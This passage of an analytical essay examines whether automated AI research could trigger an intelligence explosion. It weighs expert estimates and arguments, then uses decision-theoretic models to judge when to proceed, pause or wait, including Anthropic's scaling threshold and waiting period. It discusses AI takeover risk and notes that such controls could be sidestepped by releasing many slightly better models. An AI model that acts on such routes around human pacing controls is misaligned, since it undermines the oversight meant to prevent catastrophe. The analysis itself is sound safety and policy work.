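The loop's strength is also hard to measure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews estimates of the return to research in three branches of AI. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of one. However, the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three extend below the threshold.

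Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. If nothing else slowed it, progress would be ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. With the same λ and a return of 0.73, the bottom of the first interval, each doubling would instead take about 44% longer than the last. The average λ also calls for caution, because Jones's equation keeps λ at or below one.

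Chan and colleagues list errors that could push the estimates either way. Computing power grew throughout the period, so some gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after initial training, and including them would raise the estimated return. Researchers also approximate labour by counting people who publish papers, and the result depends on which neighbouring fields they include.

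Automation could change the return on research. Economists have tested these growth equations on economies that grow by a few per cent a year, not on laboratories with millions of AI researchers. The return must eventually fall below one, but economists can't tell from past data when that will happen.

AI companies hold much of the missing information, including what they spend on running AI models that do research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report such numbers. This would improve estimates of today's self-improvement loop, but it could not reveal the returns from fully automated research, which nobody has tried.

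### What researchers expect

When data are this weak, people often turn to expert opinion. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether and how AI would automate AI research, whether companies would release the systems that did it, and what the risks and remedies were.

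Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power came up as a constraint in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, which they often expected to be harder to automate.

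Researchers' opinions differed partly by employer. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw fundamental obstacles. Company staff have better information because they see models before release, but evidence alone doesn't explain either group's view. People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also benefit from making large promises to investors. Academics told the interviewers that their own culture rewards scepticism and that talking about an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation.

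The sample cannot show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. They designed the study to collect reasons and do not claim to measure a consensus.

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. One question asked how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast, which would fit six years of progress into two. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI did better than human researchers on month-long projects. The sample was very small, and the participants answered more than a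 year before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

Larger surveys have problems too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI, and that different wordings of a question produce substantially different answers. More data may not bring agreement, because people interpret the same facts differently. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, some observers see today's use of AI in research as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as the use of ordinary tools.

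### The burden of proof

Philosophers have argued about which side has to prove its case. Thorstad thinks that believers in an intelligence explosion do, because their claim is extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability. He adds four reasons to expect growth to slow: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, physical resources run short, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. As an example of ideas getting harder to find, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

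In a 2010 paper, David Chalmers, by contrast, presumes that AI that surpasses people will create AI that far surpasses them unless there are "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop. He considers limits on intelligence separately and sees little reason to think human intelligence is close to one. On this view, a sceptic must identify an obstacle and show that it would take effect in time.

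Chalmers offers little positive evidence for the proportionality thesis. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and argues that a fairly small difference in design ability led to the difference between a computer and nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had run out, so it cannot show that returns will hold up through many rounds of improvement. He also doubts that the difference in design ability was small.

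Thorstad's case is strongest against the most extreme forecasts. One model he criticises, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, has intelligence doubling in 7.5 months and reaching infinity after 18, but a rapid takeoff requires much less. His four reasons show that growth should slow eventually, but not that it will slow soon. Chip research is one of his main examples of ideas getting harder to find, yet its return was about 5.

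Assigning the burden of proof does not settle what to believe, because if neither side meets it, each keeps its prior probability, and the two sides disagree about that prior.

### Chollet and Lambert

In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet argued that AI self-improvement would be limited because intelligence depends on its surroundings. A brain can do little without a body, a culture and tools, so improving the brain alone soon stops helping. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet in his view, science has made roughly linear progress while the resources devoted to it grew exponentially.

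The comparison with science is useful, but whether progress is "linear" again depends on how one measures discoveries. Scientists have also never been able to redesign or copy their own brains, whereas an AI doing AI research would be able to redesign and copy itself. Chollet's point about surroundings is stronger for fields that need slow physical experiments than for AI research, where much of the relevant environment is software and chips that an AI can already use.

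Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, makes a more practical case in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, from March 2026. He accepts that AI is improving AI, but expects friction to make progress look more linear than exponential. He describes three kinds:

- Agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers balance many goals at once. Lambert puts over 90% of the difficulty of training a model well after its initial stage in the last 1% to 3% of performance.
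- Extra agents add less and less. A researcher can direct three or four, but few people could think of useful work for 300 a day, and similar models tend to propose similar solutions.
- People decide who gets the chips, and they are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth to an AI without supervision.

These frictions are real, and experiments with research agents later in 2026 found a similar weakness in judgement. But a loop can lose some of its gains at every step and still accelerate if enough of them remain. In Burtsev's model, for example, a loop that loses half of each benefit can still have a reproduction number above one. Lambert does not estimate the losses, so we cannot tell from his argument whether they are large enough to prevent acceleration. Two of his frictions also depend on people continuing to supervise the work, which full automation would change. Part of the disagreement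 is about definitions. METR (2026) notes that Lambert uses "recursive self-improvement" only for growth faster than exponential. He still expects "socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

### Fallen barriers and past plateaus

Both sides also argue from history. Optimists about AI progress point out that AI has passed many supposed barriers, including mathematical reasoning. In 2025, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. A former researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that people there remember the objections of two and four years earlier, which "just turned out to be false".

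AI's record of overcoming supposed barriers is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a particular task it will never do, but a weaker reason to expect a takeoff. People remember the barriers AI has overcome better than those that remain, and forecasts of quick success in AI have also failed for decades. AI overcame most of these barriers while companies were using exponentially more computing power, whereas self-sustaining acceleration has to work without that growth.

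Sceptics reply that rapid growth has always levelled off. In Lambert's words, "The bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential" (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve). Thorstad gives the example of world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to past population growth, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projection Thorstad cites has it levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100.

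The argument from plateaus makes it very likely that AI progress will level off, which few people doubt, but it does not show how high the plateau will be. Human population growth sped up for centuries before it slowed, and by then people had transformed most of the planet. The number of transistors on a chip had risen 33 million-fold by the time many engineers declared Moore's law finished.

El Louadi adds that nobody had observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good predicted one. This is weak evidence against one, because AI could not do AI research for nearly all of that time, so even believers would not have expected an explosion. The evidence would be much stronger if AI did most of the research for several years and progress still did not accelerate.

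### Ignorance is not a probability of one half

The evidence is too mixed for certainty about whether a limit will prevent a rapid takeoff. Central estimates of the return to research above one and the recent acceleration at Anthropic are evidence against such a limit, but experiments, training time and weak research judgement could still slow progress enough to prevent a rapid takeoff. A reasonable person could put the probability of such a limit anywhere from about 10% to 90%, though this range is a rough judgement, not a calculation.

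The probability that a limit would prevent a dangerous takeoff depends on how one divides up the possibilities, so the fact that a limit either binds or doesn't is no reason to put it at 50%. Suppose that the ceiling lies somewhere between today's capability and a million times that level, and that the danger begins at 100 times. The chance that the ceiling falls below the danger point is about 1 in 10,000 if every level in the range is equally likely, but one in three if every tenfold step is equally likely to contain the ceiling.

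| What one treats as equally likely | Probability that the ceiling is below the dangerous level |
|---|---|
| The two answers, yes and no | 50% |
| Every level of capability | 0.01% |
| Every order of magnitude | 33% |

Ignorance gives no reason to prefer one row to another.

A 50% probability based on knowledge should change less with new evidence than one based on ignorance. If you know that a coin is fair, you should still expect heads with a probability of 50% after ten heads in a row. If you know nothing about the coin and treat every possible bias as equally likely, you also start at 50%, but ten heads should move you to 92%. Beliefs about limits on AI are much closer to the second case, so a single new measurement from inside a company could reasonably change them a great deal. Some decision theorists would keep the whole range of probabilities instead of using a single number.

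## Weighing the risk when a limit has only a probability

Even if the probability of a binding limit could reasonably be anything from 10% to 90%, it may be possible to decide how fast AI should develop, because the decision also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefits of going ahead. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, the same choice is best across the whole range.

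### The confidence needed to proceed

The standard theory of choice under risk assigns each outcome a number, its utility, that measures how good it is. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the theory's rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising expected utility. One condition is that preferences are never circular, as they would be if someone preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

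Suppose a government can either let companies improve AI as fast as they are able to or hold them back. Let B be the benefit of proceeding, L the loss from a catastrophe, and q the chance of a catastrophe if no limit binds. For now, assume that a binding limit removes all the danger and none of the benefit. With the utility of holding back set at zero, the outcomes are:

| | A limit binds | No limit binds |
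|---|---|---|
| Proceed | B | B − qL |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that a limit binds, the expected utility of proceeding is

pB + (1−p)(B − qL) = B − (1−p)qL.

Proceeding is therefore worthwhile only if B exceeds (1−p)qL, which means that p must exceed

p* = 1 − B/(qL).

If q is 20% and the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, p* is 99.5%. The government should then hold back unless it is almost certain that a limit binds, and the evidence on limits does not support that much confidence.

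If the loss is only ten times the benefit, p* falls to 50%, and small changes in the other numbers change it a lot. Raising q to 30% raises p* to 67%. Lowering q to 10% makes qL equal to B, so proceeding is no worse than holding back even if there is certainly no limit. If p is between 10% and 90%, its exact value affects the choice only when qL is between about 1.1 and 10 times B. Below that range the government should proceed, and above it the government should hold back.

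Estimates of q differ widely. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, collect experts' guesses of the chance that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity, which range from under 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to over 95%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, of whom 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale.

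Such figures are usually too low to use as q, because they already allow for the possibility that AI never becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. Growiec and Prettner split the risk into four steps: transformative AI arrives, it takes over, and its goals either conflict with human welfare from the start or start out good but later go wrong and nobody can correct them. With a probability of 50% at each step, the total risk is about 19%. But if only a limit could prevent transformative AI from arriving, using that figure as q would count the limit twice. In that case, q should be the risk given that transformative AI arrives, which is 37.5%.

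### When a limit also reduces the benefits

A limit that stops AI from becoming dangerous would probably also stop it from curing some diseases or doing some kinds of work. Let b be the benefit of proceeding if a limit binds, and keep B for the benefit if none does. Holding back can also cause harm beyond the lost benefits, such as a recession. Call this harm h if a limit binds and H if none does.

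| | A limit binds | No limit binds |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | b | B − qL |
| Hold back | −h | −H |

The confidence needed to proceed becomes

p* = (qL − B − H) / (qL − B − H + b + h).

If qL is less than B + H, proceeding is worthwhile however likely a limit is. Otherwise, a smaller b raises p*, because the government gains less in the only case where proceeding is safe. In the next table, B is 1 and q is 20%, and each row adds a change to the row above.

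| | p* if L = 10 | p* if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same benefit in both states, no extra costs | 50% | 99.5% |
| Benefit only 0.1 if a limit binds | 91% | 99.95% |
| Holding back costs an extra 0.5 in both states | 45% | 99.7% |
| Holding back cuts q only from 20% to 15% | 0% | 98.8% |

These changes can reverse the decision when the loss is ten times the benefit, but they hardly affect it when the loss is a thousand times the benefit. At that higher ratio, even a policy that removes only a quarter of the danger is worth adopting.

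A limit may also reduce the benefits of AI more than the dangers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that "weak links", the tasks that hold up a whole process, will delay the large economic gains from AI but may bring some risks forward. An AI that is superhuman at programming could help somebody attack the financial system long before AI can do most other jobs. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 times the benefit of proceeding, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe under a binding limit cancels the whole benefit, and the government would have no reason to proceed even if it were certain that a limit binds.

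### What holding back costs

The largest loss from holding back may be the lives that better technology would have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a superintelligent AI could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. B should include these lives along with any economic gains.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could make AI more dangerous. Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress could be more sudden when it ended. Enforcing a long pause might require a dangerously powerful state, and a pause meant to be temporary could become permanent. If such effects made holding back riskier than proceeding, a larger L would strengthen the case for proceeding.

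*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much customers would lose from a well-run delay. In its model, a leading laboratory can fall up to a year behind its full-speed schedule before a rival might overtake it. The laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes development at the original pace. Because its supply of chips quadruples each year, after a one-year delay it can do the research it originally planned with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety.

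One version of this plan reduces the probability of losing control of AI from 75% to 8% and costs customers 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Gan does not estimate the cost of losing control, but the threshold can be applied to his figures. Even if a limit were 90% likely to bind, the delay would be worthwhile if losing control cost more than about twice the value of those five years of services, and it would surely cost far more than that.

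That conclusion depends on two uncertain numbers. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. If safety research is less productive than Gan's plan requires, a one-year delay may not make AI safe enough.

Governments can also reduce q by spending more on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on safety is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

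### Jones and the value of extra wealth

The ratio B/L is the largest one-off risk of catastrophe worth taking to get the benefit. Jones calculates it in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) for an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone when it is introduced.

The result depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. Greater wealth can improve wellbeing without limit if γ is 1 or less, but if γ is above 1, wellbeing has a maximum that no amount of wealth can exceed.

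Jones sets the value of a year of life in the United States at six times what an average person consumes in a year. If γ is 2, a year of life today then has a utility of 6, and a year with infinite wealth would have a utility of only 7. Compared with an economy that never grew, infinite wealth would be worth at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same gain without AI, so the acceptable risk falls to about 7%. If AI only raised growth to 10%, the acceptable risk would be 4.9%.

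Longer lives change the result because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%.

| Benefits of AI | γ | Largest acceptable risk | p* if q is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 1.01 | 35% | 0% |
| 10% growth | 2 | 4.9% | 76% |
| 10% growth | 3 | 1.9% | 91% |
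| 10% growth, death rate halved | 1.01 | 57% | 0% |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 2 | 29% | 0% |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 3 | 26.5% | 0% |

*The last column combines Jones's results with the simple threshold, which assumes the same benefits whether or not a limit binds.*

A small change in the risk can also reverse the decision. In a simpler version of the model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a fixed risk of extinction. If that risk is 1%, it is as bad for people as losing 6% of their consumption, so the 10% gain is worth it. If the risk is 2%, it is as bad as losing 12%, and they should never start. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to extra consumption, so eventually they should stop even at the lower risk. With γ at 1, that happens after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached 33%.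 With γ at 2, it happens after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

Jones considers γ above 1 more plausible, partly because a value of 1 or less would justify almost any risk of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. Growiec and Prettner also prefer values above 1, but warn that a few political leaders or company heads may decide whether to take the risk, and that these people may be unusually willing to gamble.

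### Bostrom and the lives of existing people

Bostrom counts years of life instead of wealth, and includes only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, instead of never, therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

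where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 33%.

In this model, a limit would be bad for people alive today. If q is 20%, launching superintelligence is well worth the risk for them even if no limit binds, because the possible gain is so large. A binding limit would protect them from the danger but might deprive them of more than a thousand years of life.

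The result is sensitive to discounting, which means giving less weight to benefits that arrive later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth of its value. In Bostrom's formula, this discount rate alone lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 44%, because most of the extra years lie in the distant future.

Comparing an immediate launch with none at all also leaves out the option of launching later, when AI may be safer. Let x be the risk today, r the rate at which safety research reduces it, m₀ the present death rate and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. The best time to wait is

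t = (1/r) ln[x(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. Waiting a year would reduce the risk by 2 percentage points, but Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people would die during that year, so a long wait isn't worth it. If the risk starts at 50% instead, the best wait is 9.4 years.

The assumed death rate overstates how many people would die during a wait. Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left die at a constant rate of one in 40 each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people are still fairly young. Using that rate in the formula raises the best wait for a 20% risk from eight months to about 11 years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people alive today would rise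 as they aged, but still far longer than eight months.

Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety research will go fastest once researchers can study a finished system. For many levels of risk, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore recommends developing the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. The pause could also provide evidence about whether the system is safe.

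Both Jones and Bostrom treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that his cut-offs would be lower if they are right. One reason to consider it worse is that it would also prevent all future generations.

### Future people

The mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving future people out. In *Full speed ahead!*, he quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. This implies that humanity's future is worth at least 10¹⁶ lives, over a million times the number of people alive today.

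Counting those future lives can reverse Bostrom's conclusion. Suppose superintelligence would give each person alive today another 1,360 years, and that future people would be equally well off if it arrived later. If an average future life lasts 70 years, the benefit of launching now would justify a risk of only about one in 60,000. If q is 20%, the government would have to be more than 99.99% sure that a limit binds before launching.

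Giving more weight to the future can favour either caution or risk. In Jones's model, if AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as discounting disappears, because the gain is finite and extinction would destroy an infinite future. But if AI also halves the death rate, less discounting can raise the acceptable risk to over 90%, because longer lives make the population grow faster permanently and so the benefits to future people also become enormous. Even if the number of births each year were fixed, doubling everyone's lifespan would be worth up to a 50% risk of extinction.

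Jones compares using AI with never using it. If a safer AI could provide the same benefits a few decades later, people in later centuries would lose very little from the delay, but people alive today could lose much more because many would die before it arrived. The interests of present and future people therefore conflict more over when to develop superintelligence than over whether to develop it.

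Bostrom points out that, among existing people, those who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. Häggström doubts that most people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's tables, even for a lifespan of a thousand years. He also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Expected utility theory cannot replace that consent, because it does not determine whose utilities to use or how to combine them.

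Even people who care mainly about future generations have a reason not to delay superintelligence forever, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these dangers against the risk from AI. If they carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year until a successful superintelligence removes them, and the risk from AI starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting is best until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%, which takes 16 years. After that, another year of safety research reduces the risk by less than the other dangers add. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warns that people who care only about their own survival have reason to accept an even higher risk.

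## Waiting, learning and conditional commitments

A government that is unsure whether a limit binds can also wait for better evidence before deciding. In 1974 two economics papers showed that a plain comparison of expected values undervalues waiting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* examined when to build on wild land. If people leave the land alone this year, they can still build next year, but once they have built, they cannot get the wilderness back. Leaving it alone therefore has an option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* similarly showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible act too often.

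Neither result depends on a dislike of risk. Both need an act that people cannot undo, and information that might change their minds.

### What a year's delay is worth

Suppose proceeding brings a benefit of 1 and, if no limit binds, a 20% chance of a catastrophe with a harm of 10. Proceeding is then worth 1 if a limit binds and 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1 if none does. If the government thinks a binding limit is 60% likely, proceeding now has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Holding back is worth zero, so a simple comparison favours proceeding.

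Now suppose that a test of whether a limit binds will arrive in a year, and that it gives the right answer 90% of the time in either case. A government that waits will proceed only if the test finds a limit:

- With probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, a limit binds and the test finds it. The government proceeds and gains 1.
- With probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%, no limit binds but the test reports one. The government proceeds and loses 1 on average.
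- With probability 42%, the test reports no limit, and the government holds back.

Waiting is therefore worth 0.54 − 0.04 = 0.50 before subtracting the losses from delay, or 0.30 more than proceeding at once. A year's delay is justified only if those losses are at most 30% of the benefit.

With these payoffs, if a limit is at least 50% likely, the general answer is the test's accuracy minus the probability of a limit, or zero if the difference is negative.

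| Accuracy of the test | Limit 50% likely | Limit 60% likely | Limit 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 90% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | 40% | 20% |

*The most that a year's delay should cost, as a share of the benefit of proceeding.*

A zero means the government would do the same thing whatever the test found. Whether the other figures justify a delay depends on how long the benefit lasts. If it lasts forever and the discount rate is 3%, a year's delay reduces its value by about 3%, and even a mediocre test is worth waiting for. If rivals or newer technology would end the benefit after five years, a year's delay loses about a fifth of it, which is too much to justify waiting for a test that is 70% accurate when a limit is 60% likely.

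If the loss from a catastrophe were instead 1,000 times the benefit, the government should hold back now, and only a favourable test result could justify starting. Such a result from a test that is 90% accurate would raise the government's confidence in a limit from 60% to 93%, still short of the 99.5% that the threshold formula requires. The test would have to be about 99.3% accurate to change the decision, and nobody has a test of AI's limits that is close to that accurate.

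Waiting can also make AI safer, even if it reveals nothing about limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because that chance depends on how carefully people build it. Suppose a year of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe in the example from 20% to 15%. Proceeding a year later is then worth 0.4 instead of 0.2, even without a test. Adding the 90% test raises the value of waiting to 0.52, only slightly more than with the test alone, because the test already prevents most of the dangerous launches.

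### When waiting does not help

If the government could proceed now and stop safely as soon as the test found no limit, waiting would have no advantage. Some steps in AI development can be reversed in this way. A company can halt a training run or shut down a model that only it controls, but it cannot recall a published method or a stolen copy of the weights. Waiting also does irreversible harm, since some of the people who die during a delay might have lived if AI had produced new treatments sooner.

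Delay also has no option value if the missing information can come only from further development. If development stops today, past data will never show whether growth was following the curve with increasing returns or the one with a ceiling at 300, because both rose 27-fold in three years. After six more months of development, the curves reach about 53 and 45, a gap that noisy measurements could still hide. After a year they reach 109 and 70, a gap that is much easier to detect. But if danger begins at 100, the curve with increasing returns has already passed that level after eleven months.

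Researchers can still learn a good deal without building stronger models, for example from the tests of large agent teams that Trammell proposed or from company data on research spending. It makes sense to wait for this evidence, which would improve estimates of how strong the feedback loop is now, but not for proof of a distant ceiling.

Rivals are a more immediate problem. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and 60% if another company does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. If a general halt would raise the chance to 95%, Anthropic should stop only if it is at least 57% likely that the others will follow.

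Every company can make this argument about itself. If two companies each consider themselves the safer one, both will continue, although both might prefer that both stop. They can avoid this problem by each promising to stop if the other does, provided that each can check what the other is doing. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP recommends using the US government's talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, which it says would create option value. This preparation is worth doing before anyone knows whether an agreement will be necessary, because waiting until the need is obvious could leave too little time.

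### Small steps

Besides launching or waiting, society can advance gradually. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman analyse this option in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a fast-growing new technology that may cause a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. Society becomes more confident that the technology is safe the longer nothing goes wrong, so the best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. If a disaster would do more damage the more productive the technology is, faster improvement can call for slower adoption.

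This kind of learning builds confidence slowly. Suppose a technology is 50% likely to be dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 20% chance each year of causing a visible disaster. The probability that the technology is dangerous falls to 44% after one year without a disaster, 25% after five and 10% after ten.

For AI, even this may be too optimistic. Years of safe use are good evidence about the model used, but much weaker evidence about a successor with new abilities. Limiting the number of sectors that use AI would also do little about a danger that begins inside the company developing the AI.

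During a takeoff, limiting the size of steps in capability makes more sense than limiting the size of steps in adoption. If each new model is 50% more capable than the last, and the developer tests it before building the next, the first model to pass a danger point will exceed it by at most 50%. With tenfold steps, that model could reach ten times the dangerous level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists two rules that would force steps to be small or separate: a limit on how much capability can rise per month, and compulsory pauses at set levels of capability.

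### Anthropic's threshold

If a company commits to stopping AI development at a certain capability level, that level has to be low enough to leave time to stop. Suppose capability is 1 today, danger begins at 100, and the company needs six months to confirm that it has reached the trigger level and to act. If capability triples every year, the trigger can be set at about 58. If progress is twice as fast, it has to be set at about 33. If progress is ten times as fast, capability rises 243-fold in six months, and the company should have stopped before today. A trigger based on the speed of progress, rather than the level of capability, can fire while there is still time to react.

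Anthropic has a threshold of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling severe risks. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets the threshold at the point where Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In early November the company stated in its S-1, the document a US company files before going public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, because METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

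METR's results are uncertain enough to fit both readings, but the delay before publication is worrying under either. The faster pace began around October 2025, and METR published its finding in November 2026. If progress stays twice as fast as before, a year's lag means an extra year of progress at the old rate. In the illustration of Cotra's extrapolation, where research starts at twice its old speed and keeps doubling, the whole explosion takes twelve months, so confirmation that took as long as METR's would arrive at the end of it.

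The word "expect" lets Anthropic act on a forecast, so the threshold could apply sooner. Good forecasts need evidence that changes before overall progress does. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it agreed that the risk from models at the time was very low, but found the supporting evidence inadequate. Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and it relied on a small staff survey. METR recommended adding earlier indicators of progress.

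The condition about causes could delay a response, because Tadepalli and METR disagree about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. But progress at twice the old rate halves the time available for safety work whatever the cause, so a company would be unwise to wait until that disagreement is resolved.

### Amodei's delay and the waiting period

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

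This is a conditional commitment about safety. Six weeks could be enough to learn whether new protections for the weights work, but probably not to learn anything about limits on self-improvement. The condition also leaves Anthropic to decide what counts as satisfactory. In another comment on StanislavKrym's post, someone asks whether the company had just finished one round of initial training and moved its chips to later stages, as it might have done anyway, and outsiders cannot easily check this.

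The delay also does little to postpone dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate as two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is low because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, because a delay can erase much of a company's lead without slowing the technology much.

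Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. He has said that Anthropic may extend its waiting period.

A waiting period works better than a single delay against super-exponential growth, because it applies to every round of self-improvement and nobody has to detect an acceleration first. A wait that takes up 4% of a year-long round would take up most of a three-week round. The waiting period also sets a minimum generation time, which rules out infinite growth in a finite time.

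The length of the wait strongly affects how fast capability can grow. Suppose each round raises capability by 50%, research stops during the wait, and AI does everything else instantly. A 14-day wait would then allow 26 rounds and a 38,000-fold rise in a year, whereas a 75-day wait would allow fewer than five rounds and about a sevenfold rise.

In practice, people and older models keep working during the wait, which weakens its effect. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 14-day wait throughout a takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, it estimates delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. The longer estimates assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposed rule, however, covers only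 models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by releasing many slightly better ones.

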